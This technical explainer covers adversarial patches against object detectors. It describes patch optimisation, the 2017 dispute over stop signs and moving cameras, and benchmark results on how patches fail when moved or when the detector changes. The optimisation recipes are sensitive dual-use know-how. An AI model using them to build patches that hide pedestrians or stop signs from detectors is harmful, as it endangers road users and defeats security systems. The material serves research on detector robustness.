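# Adversarial Patches Against Object Detectors: How Much Practical Risk Remains When the Setting Changes

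## How patch attacks work and what practical risk means

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to part of an image, that is optimised to make a computer vision model err. It may be a sticker on a road sign, a print on a T-shirt or a square of cardboard held in front of the body. The usual targets are object detectors, which find and label objects in images for security cameras, drones and driver-assistance systems. Since the late 2010s, researchers have published many patches that make detectors miss people, cars and signs, or detect ones that are not there.

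Many of these patches lose much of their effect when something about the scene or the detector changes. For this reason, *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) called the danger in the physical world questionable. The paper reported that no attack in the literature had, in a single realistic physical test, affected objects away from the patch, kept working as light and position changed, and fooled a detector that the attacker could not fully inspect. But a patch could do harm while meeting only some of these conditions.

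### From an image to boxes

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many patch studies attack YOLO detectors, a family that began with *You Only Look Once* (2015). A YOLO model divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts a few boxes. For each box, the model outputs a confidence that the box holds an object and fits it, and a probability for each class, assuming an object is there. The final score for a class is the product of the two, so a box with confidence 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9 gets a person score of 0.72.

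In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked YOLOv2, which divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five boxes per cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, most of them on background. The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-scoring box where several overlap on one object. Most YOLO versions rely on this step, but some newer ones do not. YOLO26, for example, produces its final boxes directly, according to the review *YOLO26* (2025).

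Faster R-CNN, an older design that also appears in patch research, works in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object, and another classifies them. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) contrasts this with YOLO's single pass. Faster R-CNN and most YOLO models are convolutional detectors, meaning that their basic operation is to apply small filters that respond to local patterns. Transformer detectors such as DETR use attention, which relates all parts of the image to one another.

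A patch can hide a person by pushing the score just under the threshold, say from 0.72 to 0.39 where the threshold is 0.4, without making the person look like background. It has to do this for every candidate box on that person, because if the strongest box drops out, non-maximum suppression no longer removes the next strongest.

### Average precision and attack success rate

Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds one class of object across a set of test images. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the usual calculation. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a real object's box exceeds some minimum, commonly 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Only one predicted box can count as correct for each real object. The evaluator goes through the predicted boxes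 in order from highest score to lowest. After each box, it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far.

Say the test images contain four people and the detector outputs five boxes.

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
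| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.50 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, after the evaluator replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, 0.75 from there up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that, since the detector never finds the fourth person. So AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69%.

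If a patch hides the person detected at 0.70, AP falls to 50%. If the patch instead hides nobody but causes a false "person" box with a score of 0.99, that box ranks first and lowers the precision at every rank below it. AP then falls to 48%, even though the detector still finds everyone it found before. A low AP therefore doesn't show by itself that a patch has hidden anyone, so Labarbarie and colleagues compute AP both with and without the false boxes on the patch. For one of the attacks they tested, the two figures differ by more than 60 points.

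AP figures from different benchmarks also aren't directly comparable. The benchmark for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, as *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes, so a loosely fitting box counts for less there than under the 50% rule.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images, frames or trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It is harder to compare across studies than AP because each study decides what counts as success. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) tests patches meant to suppress every object in the image. For each image, it divides the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch by the number detected with a plain white patch in the same place, then subtracts the result from 1, with a floor of zero. ASR is the average over all images. If the detector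 finds 4, 5 and 2 objects in three images with the white patch and 1, 5 and 3 with the adversarial patch, the images score 0.75, 0 and 0, and ASR is 25%. For the same data, ASR would be 0% if success meant that every object in an image vanished, and 33% if it meant that at least one did.

The white patch matters because any object placed on a scene hides part of it. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar correction for difficult views, subtracting the rate at which the model fails without any patch and calling the remainder the attack gain. The correction can be large. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) put patches on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial images and compared each with a control patch of the same size. Most of the raw success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. With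 the control's effect subtracted, the patches gained no more than 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors.

### The first adversarial patch

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Early research on them dealt mostly with changes spread over all the pixels of an image and too small for people to notice. An attacker who can only place objects in front of a camera cannot easily make such changes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made no attempt to hide the change. They confined it to one region of the image and let it be as strong as necessary. They also optimised the pattern over many images at once, so that an attacker need not know the scene in advance.

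Their targets were image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team also ran systematic tests, pasting the patch at random places into 400 test images for each patch size. They optimised one version of the patch on five classifiers together. They optimised another on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth that they had not used to design it. Both versions worked far better than the control, a picture of a real toaster.

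When Brown and colleagues tested the printed patch in a different setting, against a third-party phone app, it had some effect, but only when it took up a large part of the image. They suggest the effect may have been limited because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

They suggested that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. A classifier has to choose one label even when a picture shows several things, so training teaches it to pick out the most salient item. They therefore predicted that a detector would label the patch as a toaster without changing its other detections. To hide objects from a detector, a patch must be optimized for a different objective.

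### The optimisation problem

Most hiding patches come out of some version of the following problem:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\Big[S\big(A(p,x,t)\big)\Big]+\alpha\,L_{\text{nps}}(p)+\beta\,L_{\text{tv}}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ is a training image, and $t$ is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation. $A(p,x,t)$ is the image with the transformed patch pasted in, and $S$ is the detection score that the attacker wants to lower. The other two terms keep the patch printable and smooth, and the attacker sets their weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by trial and error.

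Thys and colleagues optimized a patch against YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to find the people, pasted the current patch onto each person, and ran the detector again. They traced the highest remaining score back through the network to see how each pixel of the patch contributed to it, then adjusted the pixels to lower the score. They repeated this process without changing the detector.

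The choice of $S$ mattered a great deal. At a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 87% of people with a patch of random noise, 78% with a patch that lowered only the "person" probability, and 26% with one that lowered the objectness score, YOLOv2's estimate that a box contains any object. Patches that lowered the product of both scores left 39% detected. One of these resembled a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. All these results are for digitally inserted patches. The printed version, about 40 centimetres square, seemed to work "quite well" on video, but the team gave no detection rate for it.

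Averaging over $t$ is called **expectation over transformation (EOT)**. Athalye and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as part of an argument about whether physical attacks are too fragile to matter. A patch optimised for one exact view can exploit details that the next view destroys, so optimising over thousands of random views forces it to rely on features that survive in most of them. Thys and colleagues varied size, brightness, contrast and noise, and rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way. Pavlitskaya and colleagues at first varied only the position, and their printed patches did not make any objects vanish. After they added random colour, contrast, rotation and size, objects did vanish, but ASR was 56%, compared with 74% for their best purely digital patch. The added robustness reduces the patch's peak strength and covers only the transformations that the attacker included.

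**The printability term** adds a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. For every pixel it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones:

$$L_{\text{nps}}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}\lvert p_{i,j}-c\rvert$$

The set $C$ is usually a generic palette. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their own printer could produce, and restricted the patch to those. The restriction weakened the attack against two of the four detectors but strengthened it against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image.

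**The smoothness term**, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right.

*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) explains that printers and cameras reproduce abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels poorly, so a patch full of fine noise loses much of its content before it reaches the detector. It also notes that the smoothness term, which penalises such changes, restricts the optimiser and lowers success in digital tests. Fine detail is also lost with distance. In the aerial setup of Shrestha and colleagues, each camera pixel spans 5.6 centimetres of ground, about the width of seven elements of a two-metre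 patch, so those elements blur together.

Of the three techniques, EOT seems to improve a patch's practical effectiveness the most. When Yuan and Zhang compared them in reconstructed real scenes, EOT with realistic geometry widened the range of views in which a patch worked, while the printability and smoothness terms mainly affected how the patch looked and printed.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

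A hiding attack lowers a detection score so that the detector misses a real object. An appearing attack raises a score so that the detector reports an object that does not exist. In a surveillance system, a hiding attack can keep a person from setting off an alarm, and an appearing attack can distract the operators with many false alarms.

The patch can sit on the object or beside it. Thys and colleagues put theirs on the person, and it often failed when it was off-centre. A patch beside the object has to affect the detection of something it does not touch, which is called a contextual effect. Labarbarie and colleagues point out that which placement matters depends on the application. An intruder may wear a patch to hide from a camera, but hardly anyone wants to be invisible to an approaching car, so the worrying case on the road is a patch on a wall that makes a car's detector miss pedestrians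 in the street.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one with minimal knowledge or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The optimisation above needs white-box access because it traces the score back through the network. An attacker without such access can optimise the patch on a surrogate, a similar model that is open to inspection, but the patch may not transfer to the real target. Thys and colleagues acknowledge that their patches transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN.

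### What practical risk depends on

Between the design of a patch and its use, four parts of the setting can change:

- light, weather and the way the camera processes colour;
- geometry, which covers distance, viewing angle, rotation and the position of the patch in the picture;
- the detector, which may be a retrained copy of the one the attacker used or an entirely different design;
- the surrounding system, such as software that follows objects from frame to frame, a second sensor, or a human guard.

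Whether a patch poses a practical risk then comes down to three questions.

A single success rate is a poor measure of whether a patch still works in a new setting, because the rate depends on which views were included. Yuan and Zhang propose measuring the operational envelope, which is the range of viewing conditions in which a fixed, deployed patch still succeeds. A patch that works only from two metres away and straight ahead has a small envelope, even if its ASR there is high.

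Most studies measure an attack's success at the component level, by the detector's output, but practical risk depends on what the whole system does, such as whether the car brakes or the alarm sounds. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) stress in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that a missed detection in one frame may matter little if the system recovers the person's identity over time. For example, if a patch hides a person in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden through 30 of them is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. Real frames are not independent, because pose and light persist from one to the next, so the true figure could be far higher. A system that needs several detections in a row before it reacts would also help the attacker. An attack that looks modest frame by frame can also be serious if it makes a tracker confuse one person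 with another for a long time.

Attackers may have little reason to use a patch when simpler methods work. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) compares an adversarial stop sign with a knocked-over one. Knocking a sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and on every detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) assesses risk as the probability of an attack times the damage. It puts the probability of white-box attacks near zero, because anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm, but it considers black-box attacks on a deployed model realistic. The evidence so far is consistent with attackers preferring simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial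 examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything.

Still, a simple attack such as knocking down a sign is not always the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may last longer before anyone discovers it, whereas every passing driver can see a fallen sign. Attackers may also need less expertise than it seems. Brown and colleagues observed that one person can design a patch and put it online for others to print, and that people who notice the patch may take it for art.

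## The 2017 dispute over stop signs and moving cameras

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed slightly altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of the photographs. This raised the worry that someone could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, replied that an approaching car's camera records the sign at many sizes and angles, so a pattern that fools the detector at one distance may fail at the next. If the car acts on a majority vote over recent frames, a few misread frames do not change its decision.

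### The July tests

The team photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the sign out of 100 photographs, and used three methods to alter each crop so that a YOLO detector would miss it. All three use the detector's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. The "fast sign" method takes one large step, the iterative method takes many small ones, and L-BFGS searches for a smaller change that still fools the detector. The team printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were so small, this is like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign.

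| Print | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attributed the weaker effect to the camera losing the fine detail of the pattern. But YOLO found only 28 of the 100 unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the comparison at that distance is based on few signs.

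Distance did not always weaken the attack. The team also altered 30 signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier and tested YOLO on those. When the signs were altered with the fast sign method, YOLO detected 47% of the prints at 0.5 metres and only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered prints. These patterns were coarser and showed up better from further away. So the distance at which a pattern works best need not be the shortest.

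For the driving test, the team fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while YOLO processed two frames per second from a windscreen camera. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise did about as well on the altered prints as on the unaltered ones.

The attack was weaker than it could have been because it pushed every number in YOLO's output towards zero, including the box coordinates, when only the stop-sign score mattered. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this. A bigger problem was that none of the three methods varied the view while optimising the pattern. Lu and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most views, and said that if nobody could, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

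### Optimising for the changes

About a week later, OpenAI published an answer, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), which agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Athalye had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, and enlarging it by just 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". But when he optimised the picture over random changes of size, rotation and position, it kept fooling the classifier under all of them.

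This is expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging over random views described earlier. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) compared it with two simpler ways of trying to make a classifier label the cat an "oil filter" at every magnification from 1 to 5. Ordinary optimisation worked only at 1. Optimising at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those magnifications but failed in between. EOT, which sampled magnifications at random from the whole range, worked throughout.

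An expanded 2018 version of the paper measured how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label under random changes of view. The average was 96.4% for 1,000 flat images and 83.4% for 200 simulated three-dimensional objects. The team also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier called a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it called an espresso in 59 of 100. The classifier also mislabeled the object in most of the remaining photographs.

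This disproved the general claim that adversarial patterns stop working when the view changes, but it did not settle whether they would fool a detector in a moving car. For the printed objects, the optimisation covered any rotation and a wide range of brightness, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units. A sign's image becomes ten times as wide as a car approaches from 200 feet to 20 feet. The target was also a classifier, which, unlike a detector, does not have to find the object first.

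### Classifiers are not detectors

The next attack used actual road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which optimises a pattern over real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, along with synthetic changes. A mask confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign. The method produced black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti.

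The team counted an attack as successful when the classifier labeled a stop sign with stickers "Speed Limit 45", provided it labeled the clean sign correctly from the same position. The stickers worked in all the laboratory images, taken from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. But the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier.

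The sceptics took up this point in October, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's photographs and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. They argue that cropping tightly and resizing to 32 by 32 pixels makes near and far signs look much the same, which removes most of the variation that a moving camera adds. A detector has to place its own box and rarely does so exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly each time. The detector also uses the surroundings, which a tight crop leaves out.

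Eykholt and colleagues later tested their stickers with randomly placed crops that kept most of the sign in view. The rate of "Speed Limit" readings fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, but the total rate of misreadings was 90% and 100%. Imprecise cropping therefore changed the wrong label more often than it prevented an error, so it probably doesn't explain by itself why the detectors did so well. It may matter as much that the RP2 team had optimised the stickers on small sign classifiers and never on YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The October test therefore also tested whether the stickers transferred to unfamiliar models.

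Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for doubt. A network that is accurate on ordinary images must make its errors in a very small part of the space of possible images. For one pattern to work across two viewing angles and a range of sizes, the image would have to stay within that part as the view changed, and it is unclear why it should. One possible answer is that training on many views of each object teaches the network to treat the views alike, so it also repeats its mistakes across views. Lu and colleagues considered this unproven. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

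### Detectors fooled

Two months later, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), fooled a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimised patterns covering a whole stop sign to lower the average stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN produced over frames from several videos. All three patterns worked when inserted digitally. The detector found the sign in 1 of 110 frames with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third. Only the most extreme pattern clearly worked in print. Faster R-CNN found that sign in 37% of frames and a real sign nearby in 74%, even though the real one was smaller. Detection rates for the other two prints were close to those for the real sign. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even digitally.

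In the same month, the RP2 team (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported success with stickers. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* described a short video in which YOLOv2 detected the stickered sign only when the camera was close. The team thought this would probably be too late for a car to brake safely. The note gave no success rates and did not explain the algorithm.

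Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) provided better evidence in *ShapeShifter* by applying EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector may propose many regions that overlap one sign, and the attack has to change the label in all of them. The step that discards redundant proposals blocks the gradient, so the team ran that step first, held the surviving regions fixed, and optimised the pattern against the part of the network that labels them. They altered only the red area of the sign and left the lettering white.

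They drove towards the printed signs in a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet away, with a real stop sign alongside. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. Across three drives with three different patterns, it recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames. A majority vote over frames would still have missed the altered sign, so the July argument fails for this detector at these speeds.

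Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) described the sticker attack in full in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Early versions failed whenever the sign moved within the image, because YOLOv2 makes separate predictions for each cell of its grid. The team then placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They tested a poster covering the sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet away and filming until the sign left the picture. They optimised both attacks on YOLOv2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to test transfer. They measured the attack success rate as the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

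| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused some of these misses. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, whose default threshold in this version was 80% confidence, whereas Chen and colleagues counted any detection above 30%. Still, in the outdoor tests on YOLOv2, stickers hid a sign in most frames as the camera approached, which nobody had shown for any detector a year earlier.

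### A fragile patch and a safe detector

The July tests showed that patterns optimised for one view tend to fail in others. For these patterns, the set of transformations $T$ in the optimisation problem given earlier contained a single view. Lu and colleagues' tests of a few fragile patterns cannot show that the detector was safe. That would require showing that no printable pattern works across the views a car passes through, including patterns optimised for exactly those views.

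The *ShapeShifter* results contain a small example of the same gap. In the indoor tests, the "person" pattern made the detector report a person from 87% of the camera positions, as intended. But from 60 degrees to the side, Faster R-CNN recognised all three signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion that such an angle produces. Someone who tested only from that position would have wrongly concluded that the attack does not work.

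Attackers can't add every possible change to the list, though, because too wide a range of transformations can leave no solution, according to the expanded version of the paper by Athalye and Sutskever. Robustness also tends to make a pattern more conspicuous. When Chen and colleagues made the "person" pattern less noticeable, its indoor success rate dropped from 87% to 13%. The sceptics were right that small, barely visible changes don't keep working as a car drives past the sign. This limits patches less, because a patch doesn't have to be hard to see.

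An attacker must also be able to simulate a change to optimise for it. Distance and rotation are easy to simulate, but an unknown detector is not, so the attacker has to rely on the pattern transferring from a surrogate. Chen and colleagues tested their 15 indoor photographs of each sign on seven other detectors, none of them a transformer. With the pattern that targeted no particular wrong label, six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" pattern did better, hiding the sign from two detectors in at least 13 photographs each, but four others still found it in 11 or more. The replies to Lu and colleagues therefore refuted the moving-camera argument for detectors the attacker can inspect, but left it largely open whether the same signs would fool detectors the attacker cannot inspect.

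The experiments also did not test how a whole car would respond. Chen and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues ran detectors on recorded video, so no vehicle had to decide whether to brake. Chen and colleagues doubted that real safety systems use off-the-shelf detectors like theirs, which recognise things like sports balls. A car that missed the sign might also stop for other reasons. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs blow over in the wind or are missing, so designers have to make cars cope with an undetected stop sign anyway. Researchers have since studied the question using a commercial car, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), and simulated driving, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

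## A patch moved across the image and a detector retrained

The stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 put the pattern on the sign itself. A patch on a wall or billboard has to rely on a contextual effect, hiding people it does not touch. Labarbarie and colleagues tested three published patches meant to work this way. Little of the effect remained after they moved the patch to the opposite corner of the image or switched to another detector of the same type. They concluded that the threat from existing patches is "low when deployed in a realistic context".

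### Changes in light, geometry and detector

The 2022 paper sorts the changes that a patch might face into three groups:

- radiometric changes, which affect colour and brightness, such as rain, snow, dim light or JPEG compression;
- geometric changes, which include the size and rotation of the patch, a crop that cuts part of it off, and its distance from the position it had during optimisation;
- transferability settings, in which the detector changes, either to a version with different parameters or to another architecture.

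Labarbarie and colleagues propose that researchers test every new patch in each of these settings and rank the attacks by the detector's AP. They measured only two of the changes, a shift in position and a change of network parameters. They published no AP figures for changes in light because their observations were "discordant".

They hoped that future studies would adopt the framework, but the field still has no common test. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that studies still differ in their datasets, measures of success and limits on the attacker, which makes it nearly impossible to compare attacks properly.

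### Three patches with different aims

The three patches were optimised for different objectives. Two of the objectives use the detector's loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer. Training a detector means lowering this loss.

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) labeled the patch as the only object in the image, then adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's loss against that label. If this works perfectly, the detector reports only the patch.

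Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, kept the true labels and maximised the detector's loss. They suspect that DPatch is weak because the detector can match the false labels almost completely by recognising the patch, and its loss increases little if it still detects the other objects. In their version, every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss.

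In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) targeted only one class, such as "person", and lowered its probability in the grid cells that contain real people. They left the objectness score alone because they wanted the detector to miss people, not to report extra ones. They argue that for a self-driving car, missing pedestrians can be more harmful than detecting many that are not there.

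With $A(p,x)$ again standing for image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in, and $L$ for the detector's loss, the three objectives are roughly:

$$\text{DPatch:}\quad \min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\; L\big(A(p,x),\,y_{\text{patch}}\big)$$

$$\text{Lee and Kolter:}\quad \max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\; L\big(A(p,x,t),\,y_{\text{true}}\big)$$

$$\text{Saha and colleagues:}\quad \min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{person cells}}\log P_i(\text{person}\mid\text{object})$$

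Only Lee and Kolter's objective, as written here, includes the random transformation $t$. Their objective also doesn't specify how the patch should raise the loss. The loss rises when the detector misses a real person, but also when it reports one who is not there, so the optimiser may produce a patch that causes false detections rather than missed ones.

Liu and colleagues' DPatch cut YOLO's mean AP, the average over all classes, from 65.7% to under 4%. But Lee and Kolter pointed out that the patch's pixel values ran outside the range an image can hold, so nobody could print or display it. When Lee and Kolter kept DPatch within that range and placed it at random positions, it lowered YOLOv3's mean AP only from 55.4% to 39.6%. Their own patch lowered it to 13.8% under the same conditions.

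Saha and colleagues also tested how a patch in a corner can affect objects elsewhere. In a deep network, the prediction for each grid cell depends on a large part of the image, and this context helps the detector recognise objects. When they shrank the filters in the later layers so that each cell depended on a smaller area, the patch no longer affected mean AP, which was 59.6% with and without it. But the ordinary detector scored 76.9% on clean images, so the change lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

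### The test

Labarbarie and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks for YOLOv2, using photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with labelled objects in 20 classes. They scaled each image to 416 by 416 pixels and put a 100 by 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner, covering just under 6% of the image. They kept pixel values within the valid range.

They used only images in which no person overlapped the patch, so it could not hide anyone by covering them. They optimised each patch on one set of images and tested it on another, first under the original conditions, then on another YOLO with different parameters, and finally on the original detector with the patch in the bottom-right corner. Moving the patch required new images in which no person overlapped its new position, which is why AP without any patch is 76.13% in the first two settings and 80.01% in the third.

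The table gives AP for the "person" class with and without the false boxes on the patch. The losses are the differences from the clean AP, in percentage points.

| Setting | Patch | AP, false boxes counted | Loss | AP, false boxes ignored | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | DPatch | 71.42% | 4.7 | 75.01% | 1.1 |
| | Lee and Kolter | 10.56% | 65.6 | 74.36% | 1.8 |
| | Saha and colleagues | 59.36% | 16.8 | 59.47% | 16.7 |
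| Other network parameters | DPatch | 73.34% | 2.8 | 75.25% | 0.9 |
| | Lee and Kolter | 60.35% | 15.8 | 75.42% | 0.7 |
| | Saha and colleagues | 75.55% | 0.6 | 75.55% | 0.6 |
| Patch moved | DPatch | 70.61% | 9.4 | 77.87% | 2.1 |
| | Lee and Kolter | 53.02% | 27.0 | 78.73% | 1.3 |
| | Saha and colleagues | 74.28% | 5.7 | 75.87% | 4.1 |

The case for fragility rests mainly on the patch by Saha and colleagues, the only one that had a large contextual effect under the original conditions. It pushed the "person" probability towards zero across almost a quarter of the image and, with false boxes ignored, lowered the detector's AP by 16.7 points. The loss fell to 0.6 points with the other network, about 4% of the original effect, and to 4.1 points after the patch was moved, about a quarter of it.

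DPatch was an exception to this pattern. It lowered the detector's performance more after the move than before, however the drop is calculated. But the differences are small, the images were not the same, and the paper does not report how much the results vary from run to run, so a gap of one or two points anywhere in the table is weak evidence.

The second network's baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists a single clean AP for both detectors, and two separately trained models would rarely score exactly the same. If the second YOLO's true clean AP were 78%, for example, the patch by Saha and colleagues would have lowered its AP by 2.5 points instead of 0.6, which is still a small fraction of 16.7 points.

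### Why the effect disappears

Another experiment by the same team helps explain the result for the second network. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, optimised a patch on an image classifier, then gradually trained that classifier into a YOLOv2 detector, saving a copy every 300 steps. The patch's effect on the network's internal features shrank quickly, and after 600 steps the patch most disturbed a largely different set of features. If a few hundred steps of further training can do this, it is unsurprising that a patch barely affects a different YOLO.

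But the team could still design a new patch for each saved copy, so retraining made the old patch useless without making the detector harder to attack. A company gains some protection if it retrains its detector and keeps the new parameters private. If it uses publicly released parameters unchanged, the attacker has the same knowledge of the detector as in the original experiment, though other conditions may differ.

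The patch may have lost its effect after the move for a simpler reason. It was optimised only in the top-left corner, so the people it had to hide were mostly below it and to its right. From the bottom-right corner, they are mostly above it and to its left, a direction the optimisation never covered. Neither paper tested this explanation.

### Whether false detections count

The table supports a different conclusion when false boxes on the patch count as errors. Lee and Kolter's patch still lowers the detector's AP by 15.8 points with other network parameters and by 27.0 after the move, compared with 65.6 under the original conditions. The patch is therefore fragile by this measure too, but its remaining effect is about as large as the largest one in the "ignored" column under the original conditions. The uncertain baseline matters less here, because the two AP figures for the second network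 differ by 15 points whatever its clean AP was.

Saha and colleagues were the first to ignore false boxes on the patch. This makes sense for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether a patch can exploit context, and such boxes are not evidence of that. Labarbarie and colleagues ignored them for the same reason, but noted that the right choice depends on the use.

*APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, instead counts a patch as successful when the detector reports an object on it, and describes such reports as a valid threat. This is reasonable for a security camera, where false alarms are a threat. On the road, it depends on where the patch is. A false pedestrian in the lane could make a car brake, while one on a wall well away from the road might not matter.

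AP is a poor guide to how serious the false detections are. Suppose 100 images contain 200 people, the detector finds all of them, and a patch adds one false person per image with a higher score than any real one. Precision never rises above 200/300, so AP falls from 100% to 67%. With five false people per image, AP falls to 200/700, or 29%. Yet one per image may be enough to set off the alarm every time. The 27-point loss after the move could therefore come from a few false boxes in most images or many in some.

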